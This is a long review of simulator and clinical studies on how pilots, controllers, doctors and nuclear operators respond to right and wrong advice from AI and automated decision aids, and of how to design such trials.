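Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. One version of the software let pilots sketch a route and calculated its consequences. Another found a route that met limits the pilot had set, and a third also proposed a route of its own as soon as the problem appeared. In one scenario, the software's route was poor because the software treated the weather forecast as certain. Pilots who had seen the software's proposal were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had sketched their own.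 The same researchers later found a similar effect among dispatchers.

The poor route was risky but not plainly impossible, so the share of pilots who accepted wrong advice depends on how risky a route must be to count as wrong. The more important finding is that an early recommendation affected how people looked at the problem. Pilots who start from a proposed route may examine fewer alternatives and judge the weather in a way that favours the proposal. In the formula for a crew's success rate, this would lower w, the chance of finding a good answer unaided, and raise b, the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

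In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots, each flying alone in a part-task simulator. At one point, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Beforehand, pilots had said that such a message would not be enough to justify a shutdown without other signs of fire. Afterwards, about two thirds remembered seeing another sign that had not been there.

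One event in a part-task simulator can't show that pilots always obey a false warning. Shutting down a healthy engine is much less dangerous than ignoring a real fire, so a low threshold for acting is sensible. The false memories are more worrying, because they suggest that many pilots believed they had confirmed the warning when they hadn't. An interview after a trial could therefore wrongly suggest that participants had checked the advice, and researchers would need eye tracking or a log of opened displays to find out whether they had. A 2001 follow-up by Mosier, Skitka and others found that crews of two made such errors about as often as pilots flying alone, so a second pilot is not a dependable safeguard.

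Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested decision aids for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wing or the tail can make an aircraft lose control, but the two need nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do.

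Accurate information helped pilots with either display. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they used the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be better unless the aid is perfectly reliable. They measured how well pilots handled the aircraft, not whether pilots accepted each message, so the study shows that wrong advice did harm but gives no value for b.

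This matters for AI advisors because most of them give commands. A controller's advisor gives an instruction such as "turn right 15 degrees", and a pilot's assistant may specify which checklist to run. If the tool also displays the evidence, the user may notice that it doesn't fit the advice. But a status display can be wrong too, and with 30 seconds left to resolve a conflict, the controller may not have time to work out a solution from the traffic picture.

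### AI assistants in cockpit simulators since 2025

Researchers at Stanford have built an assistant that searches manuals and checklists during an emergency. It runs on an iPad and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model bases its answer on passages it has looked up (Stanford University, 2026). When a warning light comes on, the pilot can get guidance within seconds instead of leafing through documents. The team worked to reduce invented or distorted information and tested the assistant in a full-motion simulator.

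According to FlightGlobal, the simulator runs covered rare and complex events that the team considered too dangerous to attempt in flight, including failures that set off further failures. Separately, 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 with and without the assistant so that researchers could measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. FlightGlobal's article came out before the results.

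If the assistant finds the checklist for a failed generator when the real problem is a faulty sensor, every line it quotes may be accurate, but a pilot who follows it will still do the wrong thing. A test for invented text would miss this error. To find out whether pilots notice it, the researchers would have to give them a genuine checklist for the wrong failure.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested JARVIS's cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that each pilot flew three situations, each once with the assistant and once without. The assistant followed the radio and helped with controllers' instructions during taxiing and take-off, supported decisions in cruise, and helped with preparations before landing. The researchers recorded eye movements, decisions, workload and situation awareness,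 and were still evaluating the data when the article was written.

Wrong advice is particularly important in this study because DLR wants to know how far such an assistant could support flights with only one pilot at the controls, for part or all of the journey. The 2001 crew study suggests that a second pilot doesn't reliably catch a false warning, but a second pilot also does many other things, and removing one leaves one fewer chance to notice the assistant's mistakes. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 14 airline pilots tried a virtual co-pilot and a remote human one in a simulator, and the researchers saw great potential for reducing workload. Lower workload helps on a normal flight, but it doesn't show what a lone pilot does when the virtual co-pilot is wrong.

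Ternus (2024) tested an advisor that monitors conditions along the route and suggests alternative airports. In an Airbus A320 simulator, 18 pilots found it easy to use and were willing to use it. This is encouraging for adoption but doesn't show that pilots would reject bad advice, since the pilots who faced the false engine fire were also willing to follow their system.

SafeTeam, another European project, has an assistant that helps pilots recognise when an approach to landing is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable, in which case they should go around and try again. Several airline pilots tested it in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, and the project reports better compliance with the go-around rule. This result is more useful than a trust rating and closer to a measure of safety, because it concerns what pilots did. A trial would also need to include cases where the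 assistant wrongly advises pilots to continue an unstable approach.

None of these published accounts describes a wrong-advice scenario or gives separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Some of the teams may have run such tests but not yet reported them. The cockpit evidence on wrong advice comes mainly from systems more than 20 years old.

### What acceptance can show about safety

A high acceptance rate for safe advice shows that the advice suits its users and that they are likely to use the tool. Accepting advice can save time and effort, since a controller who rejects a suggestion has to read it and then still solve the conflict. But acceptance is only weakly related to safety when the users are already very good at the task.

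In an invented example, a controller working alone solves 99.9% of conflicts, so 10 in every 10,000 end in a loss of separation. An advisor is right 99% of the time, and the controller accepts 75% of its right advice. Right advice then prevents about 7 of the 10 losses (0.99 × 0.75 × 0.001 × 10,000). Raising the acceptance rate to 95% through personalisation and display design would prevent about 9, or two more per 10,000 conflicts.

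Wrong advice matters far more in this example. The advisor is right in 99% of the 10,000 conflicts, but the controller would have solved nearly all of the other 100 alone. If the controller accepts 36% of the wrong advice, the lowest rate among the groups of students who used the space-capsule aid, there are about 36 new separation losses, and the total rises from 10 to about 39. A controller who accepts 75% of the right advice would have to reject about 93% of the wrong advice to do as well as without the advisor.

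The calculation is probably too pessimistic for air traffic control, because a controller who has accepted a bad manoeuvre can still see the aircraft converging, and a separate alarm may sound. A good advisor may also free the controller's attention for other traffic. But noticing and correcting a bad manoeuvre takes time, and one that looks safe at first may leave little.

Personalisation could also lead controllers to accept wrong advice more often. MUFASA found that controllers respond faster to advice in their own style, so they may also quickly approve a dangerous turn that looks like one they would have chosen. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* warns that systems designed for high acceptance could become too persuasive, and adds that research on decision support for controllers has not widely considered this risk. A trial could test for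 this effect by presenting the same unsafe manoeuvre in a controller's own style and in a colleague's, and comparing how often the controller stops it.

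## Hospitals: clinicians given safe and unsafe recommendations

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The patient's blood pressure can fall so low that the organs don't get enough blood. Doctors in intensive care raise the pressure with fluid through a drip, or with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that tighten the blood vessels. It is hard to know how much of each to give. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, explain that excess fluid can build up in the lungs, that vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and that it is still unclear whether doctors should start vasopressors early or try fluid first. Heart failure or kidney disease can limit the use of both. Guidelines can't give the best dose for every patient.

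This leaves the developers of an AI advisor without known correct answers to test it against. Engineers can later check whether an advisor was right about a leaking pipe, but if a patient dies after half a litre of fluid, nobody can check whether a full litre would have saved them.

The best-known advisor for this problem is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt it from the records of 18,143 patients. It assigns each patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, based on how earlier patients in that state fared. Its accuracy can't be computed from stored data, because most of those patients received some other treatment. Researchers instead estimate how patients would have done under its advice:

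estimated value = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Rᵢ is a score for whether patient i survived, and the weight wᵢ is larger when the doctors' treatment more closely resembled the model's advice. The rebuilt model scored 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100.

That number is much weaker evidence than a diagnostic accuracy figure. Suppose doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look grey and exhausted, but the records don't mention how patients look. More of those patients die, so the drug looks harmful. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) notes that such methods assume the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which is rarely true. Patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's suggestions had lower mortality, but *Precision medicine in sepsis* (2026) points out that this doesn't show following the model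 helps.

In the formula for a crew's success rate, p, r and w can be measured directly only when the right answer is known, and for sepsis doses it isn't. One alternative is to compare the advice with what doctors would do. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is a protocol for a "clinician Turing test" of an advisor for patients on ventilators. Its rationale is that a developer may need some sign of effectiveness to justify a trial but usually has none at an early stage. Passing the test would make the advice plausible, but it might still be no better than a doctor's. A group at Imperial College London instead labelled only the doses that were clearly dangerous.

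### Thirty-eight doctors and a mannequin

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin they could examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose the fluid and noradrenaline doses for the next hour and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior. A screen then showed the AI's doses, and the doctor answered again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if they were about to be given automatically.

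The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on stored data but had never been tested prospectively.

Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments, such as a very large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The definition builds on earlier safety work on the AI Clinician. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) had defined four clinical hazards. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when the researchers piloted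 the cases on other doctors.

| | After safe advice (152 cases) | After unsafe advice (76 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor would stop the AI's doses | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted senior help or a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average change in vasopressor dose | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

The paper's abstract gives the rejection rate for unsafe advice as 92%, which includes cases where doctors asked for help instead of stopping the advice themselves. Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, asked for help with another seven, and let six through. Counting every request for help as a rejection is a little generous, because the senior doctors in the experiment also failed to stop 17% of the unsafe advice.

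Junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, and the difference from seniors was small enough that it could easily be chance. The difference in asking for help was much larger, with juniors asking in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for juniors only if they can reach a senior. A developer could write that condition into the statement of intended purpose that medical-device regulators already require. A trial would then have to include the wait for the senior, who may be busy with another patient.

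If failing to stop unsafe advice counts as accepting it, b was about 17%, less than half the average among the students who used the space-capsule aid. This is one of the few such figures from qualified professionals in a realistic setting, but it is probably a lower limit because the doses were extreme and the doctors were not in a hurry. They also had good reason to stay suspicious, since they had already chosen a dose before seeing the AI's and a third of its advice was unsafe. Unsafe advice would be much harder to catch if a real advisor gave it only once in 200 cases and the errors were smaller.

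Doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, close to the 24% of their own disguised solutions that controllers rejected in MUFASA. Some of this may be under-reliance, but the doctors also disagreed widely with each other before they saw any advice, so many probably just preferred another reasonable dose. Because doctors stop so many safe recommendations, overrides are a poor way to detect unsafe ones after deployment. If 5% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did here, only about 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe.

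### Rejected advice can still change the dose

The researchers also measured how far each doctor moved towards the AI:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, even though doctors said they would stop the unsafe doses nearly three times as often.

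The unsafe recommendations were further from doctors' usual doses, so moving even a small part of the way towards one can be a large change. After unsafe advice, doctors changed vasopressor doses by 0.08 mcg/kg/min on average. That is about twice the usual disagreement between doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' analysis, where a first dose typically differed from the group's average by 0.04. A few doctors may account for much of the average change, and those whom the advice influenced most tended to ask for help. Still, a trial that recorded only whether doctors rejected the advice would miss this effect.

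In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop an unsafe recommendation but then let it through. A colleague following a script is probably less persuasive than a nurse the doctor has trusted for years. The experiment also can't show how often a real nurse would catch a mistake the doctor missed.

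The doctors made one prescribing decision per patient, and the case ended there. They never had to deal with the effects over the following hours, so there was no crew outcome to measure. In a real unit, a doctor who had given too much noradrenaline might see the blood pressure climb and reduce the dose. Doctors there also usually set a target blood pressure and leave the nurse to adjust the drug, which gives the team another chance to notice a wrong dose.

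### Four explanations on one screen

Along with each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations:

- how much better the model rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that had counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model

The usual argument for explanations is that they help people catch bad advice. The Imperial experiment can't show whether they changed what doctors prescribed, because every doctor saw all four explanations every time. It recorded where the doctors looked, but only for the 19 of 38 whose eye-tracking glasses worked. Only six of those 19 were senior, compared with more than half of the full group.

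Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. Fixations on an explanation averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. Nagendran and colleagues treat this as no appreciable difference and conclude that the explanations did not clearly help doctors who were given unsafe advice. But an increase of a quarter is not negligible, and they acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a difference of this kind.

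The researchers also found no strong correlation between how much doctors looked at the AI's advice or explanations and how much it influenced them, for either drug or either kind of advice. Doctors may stare at a recommendation because they find it convincing or because they find it absurd, so gaze alone is a poor measure of reliance.

A bigger problem is that the explanations for a patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to avoid adding another variable, and they list it as a limitation. The explanations therefore contained no clue to the error except, perhaps, that they didn't fit the dose. If a real model had misread a blood test, its explanation might list that test among the five most important inputs, where a doctor could spot the mistake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against explanations that reveal the model's mistake.

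The doctors rated the explanations as useful overall, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Their reports were an unreliable guide to what they had checked, as were those of the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never been there.

The doctors didn't look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors didn't try to work out what was wrong. But the doctors may not have needed to look again, since they had just examined the patient and the dose was extreme. Not looking back would be more worrying if the error were subtler.

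### Written cases: ignoring, negotiating and relying

Studies with written cases are cheaper and can recruit doctors anywhere, but the doctors read about a patient instead of examining one. In the 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues watched over Zoom as 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud about four real cases from stored patient records. The clinicians saw the first case without AI and the other three with advice from the rebuilt AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done.

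Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three considered it and then either followed it completely or decided for themselves, and two relied on at least part of it every time. The other twelve negotiated, taking one part of the advice and changing, delaying or rejecting the rest. In 14 of their 36 decisions, the negotiators agreed with the AI about fluids or vasopressors, but not both.

An acceptance rate is hard to calculate when doctors modify a recommendation. The AI Clinician recommends a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor as a pair. A doctor who gives the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor has neither accepted nor rejected the pair, and may end up with a combination that the model would have rated poorly. One clinician agreed with starting a vasopressor but would have tried fluid first and waited a couple of hours. A trial should record the doses and when the doctor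 gives them, because allowing only "accept" and "reject" would misclassify these decisions.

Across both treatments, clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't. With only 24 decisions in each condition, that difference could be chance. Explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident, but didn't make them agree with it more. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, from simplest to most detailed, so some of the better ratings may have come from getting used to the tool. Clinicians also rated the cases as harder with the most detailed display than with no AI, which suggests that the display gave them more to think about.

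Eleven of the 24 said they would have wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the response of the patient's circulation to raising the legs. They trusted such checks more than anything in the records. A doctor who disagrees with an advisor in a real unit can do these checks, but a written case doesn't allow them, so written cases may underestimate how well doctors resolve disagreements with an AI. The Imperial mannequin was an improvement, but the doctors there also wanted advanced measurements of heart function that they didn't have.

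Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tried to score decisions as right or wrong in a much larger experiment with written cases, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first compared an AI's recommendations with the care that 6,928 patients had received. The AI did better than the original clinicians overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex decisions. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. Had they always followed the AI, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time.

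These two numbers give a rough estimate of how often physicians recovered from bad advice. Even if they followed every correct recommendation, that explains only 31.8 percentage points, and the other 24.5 must have come from the 68.2% of decisions where the advice was wrong. So they found the optimal treatment in at least 36% of those decisions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they did better than they would have without AI. The estimate also depends on the researchers' labels for the optimal treatment, and any label based on stored records has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's score.

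Physicians who got less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time. The researchers think a definite recommendation, even a poor one, prompted people to reconsider their own assessment. This conflicts with the older cockpit finding that pilots did worst when a display gave them wrong instructions. Physicians reading cases may have had more time to reconsider than pilots flying an aircraft with ice on it.

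*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) describes a randomised study of another decision that often lacks an agreed answer, when to switch a patient's antibiotics from a drip to tablets. Forty-two clinicians from 23 UK hospitals worked through 12 written cases in a web app, some with an AI advisor and some with only the standard information. The advisor made no difference to how long they took or to many of their decisions, and the researchers report that clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice.

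Where the advisor affected decisions, it made clinicians less likely to switch patients off the drip, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.50). Leaving a patient on the drip changes nothing and feels safe, so clinicians may examine advice to wait less critically than advice to act. They might therefore be least likely to challenge an advisor when it is wrongly cautious.

When explanations were available, the clinicians used them only 9% of the time. A large screen beside the bed showed the Imperial doctors all four explanations at once, so they could hardly avoid them. A developer who tests explanations on such a screen and then puts them behind a button in the hospital's records system should expect far fewer people to read them.

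### Trials with whole teams

Most of this evidence comes from clinicians deciding alone, but in an emergency one person leads while others give drugs and do chest compressions. An AI advisor that helps the leader may leave the others waiting for instructions. Trials with whole teams are therefore closer to what a deployment gate for a hospital advisor would need, but few exist.

Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system*, studied decision support that appears in the wearer's field of view during a simulated cardiac arrest in a child. They randomised whole teams, each with three participants and three actors, and looked at teamwork, leadership and workload.

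In *Evaluation of a Cognitive Aid Application to Improve Non-Technical Skills* (2026), teams of a doctor and a nurse used a tablet app during a simulated resuscitation in Würzburg. The study dates from 2017, so the app is an older kind of aid. Two paramedics who couldn't see the tablet supported every team, following a script. Using scripted helpers makes the teams easier to compare, but it also removes two people who might have said the advice looked wrong. That is a serious loss in a trial about over-reliance, which would do better to let real colleagues see the screen and speak up.

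Most uses of language models in team simulations have been educational. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (2026) reports a pilot trial in which 41 students, in their existing teams, trained on simulated trauma patients with or without a language model. Confidence rose overall, but it rose more in the teams without the model (p = 0.02). Confidence is a weak measure of how well either group treated the patients. Students who saw the model suggest possibilities they had missed might have had good reason to be less confident.

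*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 experts individually on trauma care for children. They made significantly more accurate diagnoses with a display that combined AI-generated information and recommendations than with no AI, but the information alone brought no significant improvement. Neither display made a measurable difference to how long they took. The improvement seems to have come from the recommendations, so it matters a lot whether the experts would have noticed a wrong one.

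AI support may sometimes slow clinicians' decisions. *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training* (2026) cites randomised studies of supervised AI support in emergency scenarios, where decisions were more accurate and less stressful but took longer, and one recommendation was potentially unsafe. During a cardiac arrest, the delay could cancel out the gain in accuracy.

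### From the simulator to real patients

A sepsis trial at the University of California San Diego tested a language model with 66 randomised physicians. They treated 301 real patients in two emergency departments, so this was not a simulator trial. *Study: Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (UC San Diego Health, 2026) describes a system that automatically assessed the care patients received and sent the physicians targeted feedback, but did not recommend individual doses.

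Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance with the US sepsis care standard was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it (p = 0.02). The feedback had no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days, but the trial was too small to measure the effect on deaths reliably. If the patients were split evenly and a fifth of those without feedback died, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the feedback cut deaths by more than half. The result is good evidence that a language model can change what physicians do, but it doesn't show whether patients benefit.

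Ideally, researchers would test the same advisor in a simulator and then in care, and compare the results. The AI Clinician comes closest to this. Its developers evaluated it in what they call shadow mode, a form of silent trial in which off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations for batches of real patients. This let the developers find out what doctors thought of the advice before anyone acted on it. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the trial as a passive evaluation.

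MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, a study that would run the system in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units. As in the simulation, researchers would ask doctors whether they would intervene if the AI's dose were about to be given automatically. But the registry copy at AI Analytics, last updated in February 2023, lists the study's status as unknown and contains no results. The comparison would also be imperfect, because the simulation used a hypothetical AI whose advice the researchers had written, according to its registration in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*.

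Even a completed bedside study could check only part of the simulation's result, namely whether doctors object to about 29% of ordinary recommendations. It could hardly check the 83% objection rate for dangerous ones, because nobody may deliberately recommend a dangerous dose for a real patient, and a decent advisor would rarely do so by accident. It still matters how doctors respond to bad recommendations. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, which covers a study of nurses working with AI of varying quality, quotes its first author, Dane Morey, as saying that people and AI together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly. Festor and colleagues give the example of a kidney injury alert that performed well on stored data but made outcomes worse in use.

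## Choosing the simulator and the participants

A trial of an AI advisor can be realistic in three ways. Realistic behaviour means that the simulated system responds to people's actions as the real one would. A realistic workplace has the real controls, screens and alarms, or copies of them, in their usual places. Realistic organisation means that people have their usual roles, interruptions and shift lengths, and answer to someone for their decisions. *Simulation for All* (2025), a guide to building transport simulators, also counts the mental demands on the user as part of a simulator's fidelity, along with images, sound, movement and controls.

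Few trials need the maximum of all three. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), which concerns simulators that AI models learn from data, describes an older accreditation principle that a simulator needs enough fidelity for its declared use. With less, its outcomes no longer represent the real world, and the whole evaluation fails. So before choosing the simulator, the developer has to decide what the trial should find out.

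| Question about the advisor | Realism it needs most |
| --- | --- |
| Do operators understand the explanation? | Little of any kind |
| Can the crew recover after following wrong advice? | Behaviour |
| Does anyone notice the advice during an alarm flood and find the right control in time? | Behaviour and workplace |
| Does an operator object when the supervisor accepts a doubtful diagnosis? | Organisation |
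| Do people still check the advice at the end of a night shift? | Organisation |

Realistic simulator behaviour is especially important when testing an AI advisor, because both the software and the operators rely on the simulated plant data. If the developers trained the advisor on data from the same simulator, it will probably be right more often in the trial than in the real plant, where sensors drift and valves stick.

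Many of the trials described so far left out how the work is organised, although some of this is easy to add. An experimenter can phone the control room with a routine question during a simulated leak, or have a maintenance team ask for permission to start a job.

Researchers at Halden worked out a simple way to check a simulator before using it. They first tried a free basic principles simulator of small reactors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, with two former operators, one at a time. Blackett, in *Evaluation of a Basic Principle SMR Simulator*, describes how the team then rated each item in the setup green if it was usable with minor changes at most, yellow if it needed moderate changes, and red if it needed a redesign. A developer could rate a simulator the same way on each question in the table before asking a plant to release its crews.

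### The Human Performance Test Facility

Licensed operators are hard to recruit, so researchers often test students instead. The NRC has examined whether this works in its Human Performance Test Facility experiments, run with the University of Central Florida. The first four experiments had no AI advisor and mainly measured workload during a simulated loss of alternating-current power.

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes the first three experiments. Students used simplified panels in two of them, with a mouse in one and a touchscreen in the other. Former operators took part in the third. The participants checked the state of valves and lights, opened and closed valves, and reported changes in the gauges they watched.

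Students and former operators both found watching gauges the most demanding task. On a scale from 0 to 100, former operators rated the workload at 37.5 for watching gauges, 25.0 for operating valves and 23.7 for checking. Students' averages were between 30 and 40. *Novices as models of expert operators* concludes from the series that students can stand in for operators to help identify safety concerns related to workload.

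The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because watching the gauges took the former operators nearly 25 minutes and each of the other tasks took less than five. Almost anyone might have ranked the tasks the same way. Hughes and colleagues also restricted the experiments to tasks that follow rules or trained skills, because students lack the knowledge for anything else. This excluded tasks such as deciding whether an advisor's diagnosis makes sense.

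Former operators also had habits that the students couldn't have learned. Some waited 30 to 45 seconds after a gauge crossed its threshold before reporting it, apparently to make sure the reading was stable. A crew with this habit might, for good reason, respond to an advisor's early warning later than students would.

Students who had practised for 30 sessions while helping to run the experiments did better than the new students and all but one of the former operators. That one, who did as well as the practised students, was the only former operator from the plant on which the simulator was based. Those who had worked on other kinds of reactor had the most trouble, making mistakes with colours and switch directions. In US commercial plants a red light means that a valve is open, but in the military it means closed. So a licence isn't enough to make someone a suitable participant. If a crew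 doesn't know the simulated plant, its struggles with the panel may look like an effect of the advisor.

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports the fourth experiment, which involved 24 pairs of former operators. Fifteen pairs used a full-scope simulator with analogue panels, and nine used a digital part-task simulator.

| Measure | Did the two simulators agree? |
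| --- | --- |
| Pattern of brain activity across the three kinds of task | Yes, though the changes were larger on the full-scope simulator |
| Workload ratings during the run | No, higher on the full-scope simulator |
| Frustration | No, about 35 out of 100 on the digital simulator and 18 on the full-scope one |
| Extra rise in heart rate while watching gauges | No, only on the digital simulator |
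| Which operator had the higher workload | No, the turbine-side operator on the digital simulator and the reactor operator on the full-scope one |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that results from digital simulators can be "conditionally generalized" to analogue control rooms, but their experiment can't establish the conditions. The two simulators represented different plants, and the procedure had 69 steps on one and 48 on the other. The turbine-side operator had eight gauge-watching steps on the digital simulator but only one on the full-scope simulator, and that difference alone could explain why the workload shifted from one role to the other.

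A more serious gap is that the researchers could not compare how well the pairs handled the plant, because performance was difficult to measure on the analogue simulator, so they scored communication instead. The series therefore provides some evidence that cheap simulators can be used to rank tasks by workload, but very little about whether they predict crew outcomes.

### Students and licensed operators on simplified plants

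Idaho National Laboratory and its partners have compared errors directly. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) analyses data from 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students. Each participant worked alone on one of two simplified simulators, either the very simple Rancor or the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which is closer to a real plant.

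| | Students | Licensed operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on Rancor | 78 in 8,307 tasks (0.94%) | 54 in 8,368 (0.65%) |
| Errors on the Compact Nuclear Simulator | 86 in 9,048 tasks (0.95%) | 28 in 9,360 (0.30%) |
| Errors in diagnosing the fault or judging the plant's overall state (Compact Nuclear Simulator) | 10 in 50 | 0 in 47 |

Students made errors about 1.5 times as often as operators on the simpler simulator and about 3.2 times as often on the more complex one. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a very simple simulator doesn't test part of what operators know. The gap was widest in diagnosis, the work an AI advisor is supposed to help with.

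The two groups may also respond differently to automation. Students were about four times as likely to make an error when software controlled the reactor's power during start-up as when they controlled it by hand. Many of the students stopped watching the core temperature. For operators, the ratio was 1.7 and not statistically significant. But the students' result met only a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), and the operators' estimated risk of error also rose with automation, so these results don't prove that automation affects licensed operators less.

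An earlier analysis of 20 operators and 20 students on Rancor shows why researchers can't simply apply a correction to students' results. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, found that students who reported a higher workload made more errors (a correlation of 0.49), but the correlation among operators was only 0.17 and not significant. A design that lowered workload might therefore reduce students' errors but have little effect on operators' errors.

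Students' speed is no easier to convert into an estimate of operators' speed. In routine scenarios, the operators took longer per task than the students, 6.2 seconds against 5.6. *ATIM* (2026), which models how quickly people act on digital control-room screens, suggests instead that students spend extra time deciding and confirming in easy tasks, but it finds similar patterns in both groups for moderate tasks.

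Testing students can also make an advisor look far too good, because students fail more often than operators on their own. In an invented example, an advisor is right 95% of the time, and both students and operators accept 95% of its right advice and 45% of its wrong advice. Working alone, students solve 50% of the cases the advisor gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, while operators solve 90% and 80%. By the formula for a crew's success rate, the advisor raises the students' success rate by 44 percentage points and the operators' by 7.

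Students are still useful for finding confusing screens, testing the training material and rehearsing the trial, but the go/no-go result should come from the people who will use the advisor. A US military standard, in the copy on eMilSpec, also states a preference for actual users, and otherwise calls for participants who represent the intended users' range of skills and experience. NASA guidance is looser and allows requirements to specify "crew-like" participants.

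### Testing crews as crews

Park and colleagues also compare the people who worked alone with Korean crews training on full-scope simulators. Crews in digital control rooms corrected 15 of their 27 errors in gathering and reporting information. Licensed operators working alone on the Compact Nuclear Simulator corrected one of 12. The simulators and scenarios differed, but a colleague who hears a wrong reading can question it.

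Crews were much worse at correcting misinterpretations of the plant's state, correcting only two of nine across analogue and digital control rooms. Nine cases are very few, but a wrong diagnosis from an AI advisor would encourage this kind of error. Developers shouldn't assume that a three-person crew will catch an error that one operator misses.

Working in a crew also creates errors of its own. In the analogue control rooms, supervisors made 53 errors in 830 instructions to operate equipment, or about 6%. These errors can't occur when one participant does everything, and they can't occur naturally when an experimenter plays the supervisor, as in the Human Performance Test Facility. Using an experimenter keeps the runs comparable, but in a trial of an advisor, the experimenter would replace the person who decides whether to believe the diagnosis.

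Crews that already work together are a better choice than operators who first meet on the day of the trial, because people who have worked together for several years know whose doubts to take seriously. They may also have learned not to contradict a particular supervisor, and the trial should capture that too. Some crews should have a new supervisor and others an experienced one, and at least some should include a substitute, because real shifts often do.

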